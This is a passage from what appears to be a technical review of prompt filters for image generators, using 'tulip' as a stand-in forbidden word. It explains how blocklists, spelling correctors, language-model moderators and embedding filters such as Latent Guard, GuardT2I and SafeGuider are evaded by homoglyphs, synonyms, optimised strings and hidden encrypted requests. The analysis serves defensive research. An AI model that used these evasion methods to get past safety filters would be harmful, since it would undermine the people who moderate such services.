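where P(w) is how common the word is and P(typed | w) is how often someone who means w types this particular string. Suppose that a user types "Tulio", a Spanish first name. If 1 word in 100,000 is "tulip" and people who mean "tulip" type "tulio" once in 10,000 times, the product for "tulip" is 10⁻⁹. If 1 word in 10 million is "Tulio" and people type it correctly 95 per cent of the time, the product for the name is 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. The name wins by a factor of 95, and the corrector leaves it alone. If the dictionary doesn't contain the name, however, "tulip" wins by default.

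The next table shows what normalisation and then spelling correction do to four versions of the blocked word. The corrector uses an English dictionary and allows one added, missing or changed letter.

| What the user types | After NFKC | After the skeleton | After spelling correction | Restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ｔｕｌｉｐ (full-width letters) | tulip | tulip | tulip | yes, by NFKC |
| tuliр (Cyrillic last letter) | tuliр | tulip | tulip | yes, by the skeleton |
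| tullip | tullip | tullip | tulip | yes, by the corrector |
| Tulpe (German) | Tulpe | Tulpe | tulle | no |

The corrector turns the German word into "tulle", a netting fabric used for veils. A German dictionary would prevent this, but the blocklist would then need the German word as well. None of the steps helps with the other alterations from the earlier table. The encoded word "uvmjq" is too different from "tulip" for a corrector to connect them, and "a cup-shaped spring flower on one stem" contains no spelling errors to correct.

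Spelling correction makes the most mistakes on names, because dictionaries cover them poorly and many differ from a common word by one letter. Tulia, a town in Texas, is one letter away from "tulip". So is the surname in Rembrandt's 1632 painting *The Anatomy Lesson of Dr Nicolaes Tulp*. A corrector that doesn't know the surname would change it to "tulip", and the filter would then block a request for a picture in the same style. The same correction would be right in a Dutch prompt, where "tulp" means tulip, but a corrector that works word by word can't tell the two cases apart.

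### Classifiers for damaged text

Developers can train a classifier to tolerate errors instead of repairing the text. The simplest way is to add misspelt examples to its training data. A program makes several copies of each labelled prompt, randomly drops, doubles or swaps a few letters in each copy, and keeps the original label. The classifier then learns to treat "tullip", "tulpi" and "tlip" like "tulip". The tests reviewed in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* suggest that this helps, but mostly with the kinds of error the program produced. Training on dropped and doubled letters does little to prepare a classifier for Cyrillic letters.

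A character-level model avoids the tokeniser's unfamiliar fragments by processing each letter separately, while a byte-level model, such as Google's 2021 language model ByT5, processes the bytes of the encoded text. For either model, "tullip" is "tulip" with one extra symbol.

Reading text one character at a time makes the input longer. The prompt "a red tulip in the rain" is 6 tokens if each word is one token, but it has 23 characters, including spaces. Most language models compare every position with every other, so the number of comparisons rises from 36 to 529. The extra computation is trivial for a short prompt but becomes significant in a large model that handles long texts. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from 2024, reduces the computation by grouping bytes into patches, with longer patches where the next byte is easy to predict.

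Neither method guarantees that a typo won't change the classifier's decision. Jones, Jia and colleagues obtained such a guarantee in *Robust Encodings* (2020) by replacing each word with a code before it reaches the classifier. They designed the codes so that a word and its typos usually share one. If "tulip" and "tullip" have the same code, the classifier receives identical input for both and has to give them the same score.

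Real words can also be typos of one another. If the function gives one code to any two words that differ by a single letter, "tulip" shares a code with "Tulio", "Tulio" with "Julio", and "Julio" with "Julia", so the classifier can no longer distinguish a tulip from a woman called Julia. Jones and colleagues therefore grouped words in a way that balanced protection against typos with the ability to tell words apart. Across six standard language tasks, a classifier with these codes averaged 71.3 per cent accuracy even when an opponent chose the most damaging typos from a large set. An earlier system that corrected spelling before classifying the text reached 35.3 per cent against a simpler attack.

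The guarantee covers only the typos for which the researchers designed the codes, not synonyms, descriptions or translations. Larger language models have since become good at rebuilding damaged words without special codes, as the experiments on single-character input showed. A general language model is therefore the more natural candidate for a filter that has to handle every kind of change.

### Language models as moderators

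A language-model moderator receives the prompt with instructions to decide whether it breaks the rules. It can draw on what it learned about language in training, so it doesn't need an example of each forbidden phrase. A language model trained on history books can probably connect "the flower of the Dutch bulb craze" with tulips, which a blocklist can't do unless someone has added that phrase.

On CoPro, the 7-billion-parameter model handled synonyms much better than the blocklist did. When synonyms replaced the forbidden words for known concepts, the blocklist's detection rate was only 10 percentage points above its false-refusal rate. The model's accuracy of 0.764 implies that the same gap was 53 points for the model. Liu and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracies for the held-out concepts: 0.746 on explicit prompts, 0.757 on synonyms and 0.862 on adversarial prompts.

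The model missed at least 24 per cent of the explicit prompts, though, which contained the forbidden word itself. Its false-refusal rate for the known concepts, F, was again the same in all three tests. Its accuracy of 0.867 on adversarial prompts implies a detection rate of F plus 73.4 points. No detection rate can exceed 100 per cent, so F was at most 26.6 per cent. Its accuracy of 0.747 on explicit prompts implies a detection rate of F plus 49.4 points, which is at most 76 per cent.

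Some of these misses may reflect a disagreement about what is harmful. For example, CoPro treats "alcoholic" as a harmful concept, and one of its unsafe prompts describes a woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle. A model that was not given the list of harmful concepts could reasonably accept that prompt. It is more surprising that the model did best on adversarial prompts. Perhaps it was responding to their meaningless strings rather than their hidden meaning.

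Liu and colleagues also tested how much a filter improves the images users receive. They generated a picture from each prompt in Unsafe Diffusion, a collection from another research team, and used a blank image whenever the filter blocked the prompt. Image classifiers then marked 31.5 per cent of the pictures as inappropriate with the blocklist as the filter and 13.8 per cent with the language model. On a second collection, the figures were 27.8 and 13.3 per cent.

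The model takes 0.383 seconds to check each prompt, between 0.6 and 16 per cent of the time that Li and colleagues measured for generating an image, so a user would hardly notice the delay. But if each of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images needed one such check, the checks would take about 1.5 billion seconds of computing a week, enough to occupy around 2,500 machines continuously. Processing many prompts together could reduce this considerably.

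The model in this test dates from 2023 and had no special training as a moderator, so a current one would probably do much better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes the service's written policy as part of its input, so staff can change a rule by editing a sentence. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from the same year, covers 119 languages and dialects, which matters for prompts such as "Tulpe" and "郁金香". Its smallest version has only 0.6 billion parameters.

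A language model used as a moderator is harder to audit than a blocklist, because it has no matching term to log and its explanation of a decision may not describe the real cause. A small change to its instructions can also affect unrelated prompts, so staff have to test every update more widely. A service can run the cheaper blocklist first and use the language model to check the remaining prompts for new wording, but it then has to maintain and test both.

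### A limit from cryptography

A more basic objection applies to every filter weaker than the generator. If the generator can decode something that the filter can't, a user can hide a request in it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned this objection into a theorem about language models. It has four premises:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
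- Innocent prompts are varied enough that a program writing them makes many random choices.
- The model is one that the proof constructs specially.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

If these premises hold, a program can write adversarial prompts about as quickly as innocent ones, and the filter cannot tell the two apart, so it must either accept the adversarial prompts or refuse innocent ones as well.

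The puzzle in the proof uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Its solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

which means starting with r, squaring it t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The creator has a shortcut, because the exponent 2^t can be replaced by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

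If p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 100, then n = 55. A solver who doesn't know the primes squares 100 times. The creator divides 2¹⁰⁰ by 4 × 10 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 16, and needs only 2¹⁶ mod 55. Four squarings give 4, 16, 36 and 31, so the answer is 31. Real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits because anyone can factor 55.

The other half of the proof shows how to hide a message inside an innocent prompt. A program might write prompts by choosing "grey" or "white", then "cat" or "dog", then "asleep" or "awake", with a coin toss for each choice. If 0 selects the first word and 1 the second, the bits 1, 0, 0 give "white cat asleep", and anyone who knows the program can read the bits back. An attacker replaces the coin tosses with the bits of an encrypted message. Well-encrypted text looks random, so the resulting prompts look exactly like innocent ones. Ball and colleagues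 extend the method to choices with unequal probabilities by saving the unused part of each random number for the next word.

The encrypted text contains a forbidden request, and the solution to the puzzle is the decryption key. The specially constructed model reads the bits back from the prompt, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can detect only the description of a sleeping white cat.

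### Whether the theorem applies to image generators

The premise about speed usually holds, since services want fast filters and generators are slow. But in the theorem, the model uses its extra time to solve the puzzle. An image generator spends most of its time removing noise from the latent, which does not help it understand the prompt.

The premise about variety fails for older generators because their prompts are too short. Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts 77 tokens, two of which are start and end markers. Each of the other 75 is chosen from 49,152 possible tokens and can carry at most 15.6 bits, so a whole prompt carries at most about 1,170 bits, and ordinary English carries far less. The hidden text has to include a hashed version of n and a number r of similar length, which together take up about 4,000 bits with the 2,048-bit numbers common in cryptography. A smaller n would be enough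 if the filter had only a fraction of a second to factor it, but even 512-bit numbers would leave hardly any room for natural wording. Generators that accept prompts of several pages don't have this problem.

The specially constructed model is less realistic. CLIP sends a prompt through a fixed stack of layers once, and nothing in its training would teach it to square enormous numbers thousands of times. A language model that rewrites prompts could in principle do longer calculations, especially if it could use a calculator or run code, but someone would have to tell it to look for a hidden message. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them.

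Two further theorems cover filters that have much more time to run, including filters slower than the model. One assumes that the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the other that the model has a public key known to both the attacker and the filter. Either attack would require someone to build the secret into the generator, so the risk is small for a service that trained its own generator and slightly larger for one that downloaded a generator from an unknown source.

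Filters that edit prompts instead of refusing them have a similar limit. Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can defeat such a filter if the hidden message survives its edits, as a watermark survives small changes to a text. Their theorem on output filters assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the output. That may be true of a long business plan, but a tulip in a finished picture is usually easy to recognise.

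The theorem shows that no fast filter can be safe with every possible image generator, but it doesn't show that a given filter will miss many prompts for Stable Diffusion or Z-Image.

### The assumptions after October 2026

Theorems of this kind depend on certain problems being hard, and in October 2026 AI systems showed that several famous problems are easier than researchers had believed. OpenAI's refuted the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It said that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for a formula with n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's time as roughly

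2^(n × log log n / √log n)

ignoring constants and smaller factors. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

The time-lock puzzle never relied on the hypothesis, so this doesn't break it. It assumes that factoring n is hard and that nobody can shortcut the squarings. Fortnow points out that the algorithm offers no improvement for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Similarly, translating factoring into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm would be far slower than using methods mathematicians have had since the 1990s.

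If the attacker can send many prompts, the shared-secret theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine describes these as easy to carry out but hard to reverse. The public-key theorem assumes that public-key encryption exists. Both assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that this question is still open, and he expects that the new algorithm will never beat existing 3-SAT programs in practice. Both theorems also limit the filter to polynomial time, and the new algorithm takes longer than polynomial time.

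October's other results concerned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) defines 3SUM as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths as finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had believed that 3SUM could not be solved in substantially fewer than about n² steps, or shortest paths in substantially fewer than about n³. Both problems were already solvable in polynomial time, so the filtering theorems, which need a stronger kind of hardness, could not have depended on them.

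Results from November bear more directly on the theorem. Ball and colleagues mention newer time-lock puzzles based on learning with errors, the problem of solving equations that contain small random mistakes. Anthropic has since published a quantum algorithm for some structured versions of this problem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured version, and no better attack on mainstream systems of either kind using an ordinary computer. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, uses the October refutation to derive an attack that does run on an ordinary computer, but it is not practical and works only on structured versions under certain conditions.

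The published results therefore do not refute the theorem, but confidence in its assumptions is lower than it was in 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems. Government agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, adds that the findings came from OpenAI and Anthropic and are separate from the published work on lattices. If one of these findings broke time-lock puzzles, Ball and colleagues' proof for fast filters would no longer hold, but this would not give anyone a working filter.

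### An equally capable filter, or a stricter one

A service can answer the objection by making its filter as capable as the generator, but Ball and colleagues, writing about language models, see little point in this. A filter that capable could replace the model that the service doesn't trust, and the service would still need a way to ensure that the filter itself was safe.

The first of these arguments is weak for image generators, because a text moderator can't generate images. The moderator also has to match only the part of the generator that processes language. Z-Image's text encoder has about 4 billion parameters, fewer than the model that Liu and colleagues tested as a moderator, and even the prompt rewriter of Qwen-Image-2.0 has 9 billion. If the rewriter decodes "uvmjq" into "tulip", the service can run its text filter again on the rewritten prompt, where even a blocklist would catch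 the word. This doesn't work if the text encoder does the decoding, because it produces numbers instead of words. Two models of equal size may also interpret the same string differently.

The alternative is to refuse any prompt that the filter can't read. A filter doesn't need to decode "uvmjq" to notice that it isn't a word in any language it knows. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens of a prompt, then

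perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a language model gave the four tokens of an ordinary prompt probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The prompt's perplexity would be the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 256, which is 4. If each token of an encoded prompt had a probability of 1/1,000, that prompt's perplexity would be 1,000. A service could set a threshold between the two and refuse every prompt above it.

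Rejecting prompts with high perplexity should work well against prompts that contain optimised strings. Zhang and colleagues observe that most attack methods add a noise word or rewrite the whole prompt, and that these large changes are easy to detect. The rule is more likely to block legitimate prompts from people with unusual names, speakers of languages that the model knows poorly, and anyone who wants a picture of a car with a particular number plate. It offers no protection against a clear description such as "a cup-shaped spring flower on one stem", which has low perplexity because it is good English. The hidden messages of Ball and colleagues would also pass, since in their proof each adversarial prompt is as probable as an innocent one.

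## The case for reading the prompt through the generator's own encoder

If a text encoder decodes "uvmjq", it outputs numbers instead of words, so a text filter has no decoded text to check. A filter built on the generator's embeddings takes those numbers as its input. It doesn't have to correct spelling or translate words, because it uses the same encoding of the prompt as the generator.

This changes what a user has to find. Against a text filter, any string will do if the filter misses its meaning and the encoder doesn't. Against an embedding filter, the user needs an embedding that the filter accepts and from which the generator still draws a tulip. Suppose that the filter's score never changes by more than L times the distance that the embedding moves. To bring a blocked prompt with score f(p) below the threshold t, an alteration then has to move the embedding by at least

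(f(p) − t) / L

With a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and L = 2, that distance is 0.2. If a move of 0.2 is usually enough to turn the tulip into something else, an alteration that gets the prompt past the filter will usually also lose the tulip. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *GuardT2I* that an attacker's two aims conflict in this way, and Qi and colleagues make the same argument for their own filter.

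An embedding filter can improve when the encoder improves. With the encoder that Struppek and colleagues retrained on look-alike characters, it would probably score "tuliр", with its Cyrillic last letter, almost the same as "tulip". The filter can also improve if a language model rewrites the prompt first, since the embeddings then come from the rewritten text.

*InGuard* points out that separate filters often use compact language models for speed. A classifier on the embeddings also has the advantage of using the generator's larger encoder without running a second one.

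However, nothing in an encoder's training keeps L small or groups the forbidden subjects together. CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, so a developer has to add something to it to separate acceptable prompts from unacceptable ones. Latent Guard, GuardT2I and SafeGuider do this in different ways.

### Comparing the prompt with a list of concepts

The simplest embedding filter computes the cosine similarity between the whole prompt and each forbidden word, and blocks the prompt if any similarity is high. Liu and colleagues tried this with CLIP on CoPro's known concepts. It classified 62.8 per cent of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones were explicit, 55.7 per cent when they contained synonyms and 50.4 per cent when they contained optimised strings. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A single word has too little effect on the embedding of a whole prompt. For example, "A tulip leans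 in a blue vase" and "A candle leans in a blue vase" differ in only one of their seven words.

Latent Guard leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a small trainable layer that picks out the part of a prompt relevant to one concept at a time. The layer uses cross-attention, a calculation in which the tokens of one text determine how much weight each token of another text gets. Let z_c be the encoder's output for the concept and z_p its output for the prompt. The layer multiplies them by tables of learned numbers, W, to get

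Q = z_c W_Q,  K = z_p W_K,  V = z_p W_V

and then computes

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d),  h_p = A V

Each entry of Q Kᵀ scores how well one token of the concept matches one token of the prompt. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists being compared, keeps the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the last step uses these weights to average the prompt's tokens.

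Suppose the concept is "tulip" and the six words of "a red tulip in the rain" get scores of 0, 1, 4, 0, 0 and 1. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "tulip" a weight of 0.87 and each other word 0.04 or less, so the average mostly reflects "tulip". If "candle" replaces "tulip" in the prompt and scores 0.5, no word gets a weight above 0.27, and the average is a blend of unrelated words. Latent Guard does 16 of these calculations in parallel, each with its own learned tables and d = 128, and combines the results into one embedding.

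The prompt's final embedding thus depends on the concept, and a list of 578 concepts produces 578 versions of that embedding. Each concept also gets its own embedding, h_c, from a separate learned table.

### Training on pairs

The training data consist of 32,528 unsafe captions for the 578 known concepts and a safe rewrite of each caption. Liu and colleagues used only explicit captions for training, so the filter had no examples of synonyms or optimised strings.

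The training method is contrastive: it pulls matching embeddings together and pushes others apart. Each step takes 64 different concepts, each with one unsafe caption and the safe rewrite of that caption. For the concept "tulip", the tulip caption is the only match. The other 127 captions are all mismatches: the 63 unsafe captions for other concepts, the candle caption and the 63 other safe captions. With one match, the standard form of the loss is

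loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

where s⁺ is the concept's similarity to its match, s⁻ is its similarity to a mismatch, the sum runs over all the mismatches, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly small differences count.

Suppose τ = 0.1 and the candle caption is the only mismatch. If "tulip" has a similarity of 0.8 to the tulip caption and 0.6 to the candle caption, the loss is 0.127. If training lowers the 0.6 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.002. The two captions differ in little besides the flower, so the layer can lower that similarity only by giving weight to the flower.

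Removing parts of the method shows how much each one contributes. Liu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the threshold. For the known concepts, the results were:

| Unsafe version | Full method | Without cross-attention | Without safe captions |
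|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.922 |
| Synonym | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.607 |
| Adversarial | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.587 |

When trained without the safe captions, the filter still ranked explicit prompts well but did little better than chance on altered ones. It had learned to tell one forbidden concept from another, which is possible from the forbidden word alone, but its training had not required it to distinguish a forbidden concept from a safe one in the same context. Cross-attention made little difference except on optimised strings.

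### Blocking a prompt and editing the list

To check a prompt, Latent Guard computes

distance = 1 − cos(h_c, h_p)

for every concept on the list, and blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold γ. If γ is 0.4 and a prompt's distance from "tulip" is 0.15, the service blocks it, even if every other concept is far away. The service can compute and store the concepts' embeddings in advance.

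Adding a concept requires only its embedding, with no retraining. CoPro's held-out concepts test this directly, since Liu and colleagues put them on the list only after training. The filter's accuracy hardly changed:

| Unsafe version | 578 known concepts | 145 held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.868 | 0.867 |
| Synonym | 0.828 | 0.824 |
| Adversarial | 0.829 | 0.819 |

The plain blocklist did better on explicit prompts for held-out concepts, and the language model did better on adversarial prompts, but neither did well on all three versions. Latent Guard's accuracy on synonyms for known concepts implies a detection rate 65.6 percentage points above its false-refusal rate, compared with 10 for the blocklist. It still made many errors, missing at least 8 per cent of these synonym prompts by the same calculation as for the language model. Its AUC of 0.985 on explicit prompts suggests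 that it could have exceeded 86.8 per cent accuracy there with a threshold chosen for that test, but Liu and colleagues used a single threshold for all of CoPro, as a real service would probably have to.

Removing a concept from the list is less reliable than adding one. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the concepts held out of training on the list, accuracy on explicit prompts fell from 0.867 to 0.620, as it should if the filter depends on the list. For concepts the filter had been trained on, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 0.868 to 0.810. An accuracy of 0.810 requires a detection rate of at least 62 per cent, so most of the blocked prompts must have concerned concepts no longer on the list. If staff delete "tulip" after training the filter on it, the filter may still block requests for tulips.

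One explanation is that related concepts remained on the list. Another is that the layer had learned a general difference between safe and unsafe captions. When Liu and colleagues plotted its embeddings, the safe and unsafe prompts formed separate regions, although the layer had been trained only to match captions with concepts.

### Latent Guard on other people's prompts

CoPro's prompts all came from the same process as the training data, so Liu and colleagues also tested two outside collections. Accuracy was 0.794 (AUC 0.873) on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.701 (AUC 0.749) on I2P++, which combines unsafe prompts from online communities with ordinary picture captions. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose a new threshold for each collection. A service can do that only if it already has labelled examples of what its users will type.

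The concept list helped here too. A classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same captions to label prompts as safe or unsafe, reached 0.737 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.654 on I2P++. With only half of the listed concepts, Latent Guard fell to 0.600 and 0.629. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on the list and that nobody can write down every concept in advance. Staff using such an embedding filter have fewer spellings to anticipate, but they still need to work out in advance which subjects to list.

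Liu and colleagues tested Latent Guard by substituting a blank image for each blocked prompt. Classifiers marked 47.1 per cent of the pictures from Unsafe Diffusion prompts as inappropriate without any filter and 2.9 per cent with Latent Guard. On the unsafe prompts used to build I2P++, the share fell from 36.5 to 6.6 per cent. A filter that refused everything would score zero on this measure, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from refusing harmless requests.

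Speed is the clearest advantage. The added layer has 1.3 million parameters, and checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory. With longer lists, the slowest test took about 35 milliseconds. At one millisecond each, checking the prompts for 4 billion images a week would keep about 7 machines busy, compared with around 2,500 for the language model.

### Translating the embedding back into words

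GuardT2I turns the embedding back into a sentence that staff can read and software can check. Zhang and colleagues therefore class it as a method that transforms prompts, and Latent Guard as a classifier.

The translator is a language model with 434 million parameters and extra attention layers through which it receives the embedding. Yang and colleagues trained it on 10 million picture captions from the web. They ran each caption through the generator's text encoder and trained the model to reproduce the caption from the result, minimising

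loss = −Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens, embedding)

This training needs no labels or adversarial prompts, because the correct output for each caption is the caption itself. The captions were deliberately left unfiltered, since a model that had never seen forbidden subjects could not name them.

The model returns ordinary prompts almost unchanged. For example, it turned "an image of a birthday gift certificate" into "an image of a gift certificate for a birthday". It sometimes repeats details, and its version of a prompt about the view from a porch mentioned the house and the mountains twice each. It translates an optimised string into something quite different from what the user typed. If a string of meaningless fragments had nearly the same embedding as "a red tulip", the translation would probably mention a red tulip.

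GuardT2I then makes two checks. It searches the translation for forbidden words, using a list that has 25 terms in the published version. It also uses a separate model to compare the translation with the original prompt, and treats low similarity as a sign of hidden content. The service blocks any prompt that fails either check.

The word list makes the decision easy to explain but adds little to detection. On four collections of adversarial prompts, Yang and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.597 with the word list alone, 0.946 with the similarity check alone and 0.956 with both. GuardT2I thus mostly detects a mismatch between the typed text and its embedding. A mismatch is good evidence of an optimised string, but a plainly worded request doesn't produce a mismatch. If someone asks for "a cup-shaped spring flower on one stem" and the translation repeats the description, the similarity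 is high and the word "tulip" never appears, so the prompt passes both checks.

One failure that Yang and colleagues report fits this pattern. GuardT2I accepted a request for a fake news picture of Donald Trump, and the researchers suggest adding his name to the word list. That would also block requests for realistic but harmless pictures of him, and the list would need every other politician's name too.

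The opposite error can occur when the translator fails to reproduce a rare term, which lowers the similarity even though the user was hiding nothing. Yang and colleagues reply that the generator often can't draw such terms either, so the user loses little from the refusal. This is plausible for an obscure technical word, but less convincing for an unusual name in an otherwise ordinary prompt, since the user might have been happy with the rest of the picture.

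GuardT2I's translation and comparison take 0.059 seconds, while generating the picture takes 17.8 seconds in the same test. GuardT2I can also run while the generator is working and stop it if the prompt fails a check, so users whose prompts pass don't wait longer.

### Scoring the end marker

SafeGuider's recogniser takes the embedding at the end marker and outputs the probability that the prompt is safe. SafeGuider uses no concept list or translation.

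The end marker is a natural choice with CLIP, because it draws on every token before it and its output served as the summary of the caption during CLIP's training. Qi and colleagues looked for further evidence in the encoder's 12 layers. For a sentence about a man with a red umbrella, the marker spread its attention fairly evenly in the first six layers and concentrated it on words such as "man" and "umbrella" in the last six. The effect was much smaller when averaged over whole collections, where the share of the marker's attention that went to meaningful words rose from 81.3 to 82.1 per cent for harmless captions and from 74.7 to 75.2 per cent for adversarial prompts. CLIP's design and training are therefore better reasons for using the marker than this shift in attention.

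The recogniser is a network with three layers, each narrower than the one before. Its training and test data came from 19,860 prompts:

- 9,275 harmless captions from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with their descriptions;
- 8,585 unsafe prompts that mostly replace explicit terms with euphemisms or indirect wording;
- 2,000 unsafe prompts containing optimised strings.

About 80 per cent went into training. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that prompt i is safe, training minimises

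loss = −mean of log pᵢ over safe prompts − mean of log(1 − pᵢ) over unsafe prompts

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 if the prompt is safe and 2.303 if it is unsafe, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Averaging the loss separately for each group gives both groups equal influence although their sizes differ. On collections not used for training, the recogniser missed at most 5.48 per cent of unsafe prompts.

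### Editing a blocked prompt

A service can refuse the prompts that the recogniser flags, but SafeGuider has a second step that tries to salvage them by deleting tokens until they become acceptable.

The program first removes each token in turn, runs the shortened prompt through the encoder and measures how much the safety score rises. It then looks for a good combination of deletions by beam search, which keeps six promising candidates in each round and extends them in the next, for at most 25 rounds. The goal is a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-marker embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original's. If tulips were forbidden, the program might shorten "a red tulip in the rain" to "a red in the rain", and the generator would draw some other red object in the rain.

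This suits the careless users whom Qi and colleagues want to help, since they get a picture instead of an error message. False alarms also matter less, because a harmless prompt loses a few words instead of failing. With both steps, the average time per prompt rose from 65 to 77 seconds.

Editing appears to be less safe than refusing. On six collections of sexual prompts, editing removed 82 to 93 per cent of the nudity that a detector found in unfiltered pictures. On one of these collections, the recogniser alone let through 5.48 per cent of the prompts, whereas about 17 per cent of the nudity remained after editing. The two figures measure different things, but the difference is large enough to matter to a service with strict rules, which could refuse the lowest-scoring prompts and edit only the borderline ones.

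### From the embedding to the picture

All three methods assume that the embedding reveals what the generator will draw. This is partly true, because in the designs tested here the prompt affects the picture only through the embedding. But the picture also depends on the starting noise and on associations that the drawing network learned from its training pictures. For example, a prompt for "Dutch fields in April from the air" names no flower, but many of the resulting pictures could well contain tulips, because photographs of Dutch fields in April often do.

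A filter trained on captions has no direct way to learn what the generator will draw. CoPro's labels depend on whether a caption contains a forbidden concept, not on what the generator would draw from it. An embedding filter trained on these labels uses the generator's encoding of the text, but its definition of an unsafe prompt still comes from text alone. Developers could instead label prompts by the share of their pictures that contain the forbidden concept, though they would have to generate many pictures per prompt.

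Li and colleagues provide some evidence that signals from later in the process are easier to use. With thresholds that blocked at most 5 per cent of harmless prompts, Latent Guard and GuardT2I each caught 40 to 43 per cent of unsafe prompts on average, while their own detector, which measures how the drawing network responds to the prompt in its first 15 steps, caught 92 to 96 per cent. The comparison doesn't prove that the embeddings lack the necessary information, because Li and colleagues fitted separate detectors for nudity and violence on each generator, whereas Latent Guard has to cover hundreds of concepts with one layer. By step 15, the drawing network has also done a great deal of computation on the embedding, which a layer with 1.3 million parameters can hardly reproduce.

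SafeGuider's recogniser is also limited because it uses only the end marker's row of the embedding table, while Stable Diffusion's drawing network uses all 77 rows. Two prompts could in principle have similar end-marker rows but differ in the others. Qi and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the end-marker row of an unsafe prompt with one from a harmless prompt. The recogniser accepted the altered table, but they argue that no user could exploit this, because a real prompt determines all the rows together and no text would produce that combination. Their argument rules out an arbitrary swap, but it doesn't establish how far the end-marker row of a real prompt can differ from what the other rows would lead the generator to draw.

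### Harm or the marks of a dataset

A detector can score well by learning how its unsafe examples were written, without learning what makes them unsafe. SafeGuider is the most vulnerable to this problem because its harmless and unsafe prompts came from different sources.

Qi and colleagues measured the distance between the groups with maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two collections of embeddings have the same distribution and grows as they differ. The distance from harmless captions was 0.496 for reworded unsafe prompts and 0.993 for optimised strings. The researchers take this as evidence that the end marker captures the difference between harmless and adversarial prompts. But optimised strings are full of fragments that no caption contains, so they would be far from ordinary captions even if they produced harmless pictures. The two kinds of unsafe prompt were even further apart,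 at 1.000. If the embeddings mainly captured harm, these two groups should have been closer to each other than to the harmless captions.

Style may also distinguish the reworded prompts. One of the paper's examples ends by naming an illustrator and an art website, which is common in prompts for image generators and rare in captions of web pictures. A recogniser trained on these collections could flag prompts simply because they ask for a digital illustration.

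The harmless examples include some with alarming words, such as a caption about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones" and one about training medical students to treat gunshot wounds, so the recogniser can't rely on vocabulary alone. Its miss rate also stayed low on prompts from sources it had not been trained on. These tests show that it learned more than the quirks of particular collections. They are weaker evidence that it learned to recognise harm, because the new harmless prompts were again picture captions and the new unsafe prompts still came from collections of attacks.

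Latent Guard avoids the most obvious version of the problem, since its training data contains no adversarial prompts and each safe caption is a rewrite of an unsafe one. But Liu and colleagues introduced a different pattern by instructing the language model to turn each caption into "a very positive statement". A filter could therefore learn to separate gloomy captions from cheerful ones, which would help it with synonyms and optimised strings because the surrounding words keep their tone. This could explain part of the sharp drop in AUC without the safe captions, and why the filter tends to block known concepts that are no longer on its list. It can't be the whole explanation, because cutting the list reduced accuracy so much for held-out concepts. A fairer set of safe captions would include sad or frightening scenes that break no rule.

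GuardT2I was trained only on ordinary captions, so it can't have memorised the features of particular attacks. However, its similarity check responds more to how strange a prompt is than to how harmful it is. The check is therefore strong against optimised strings, but GuardT2I relies on a short word list to catch harmful requests in plain language.

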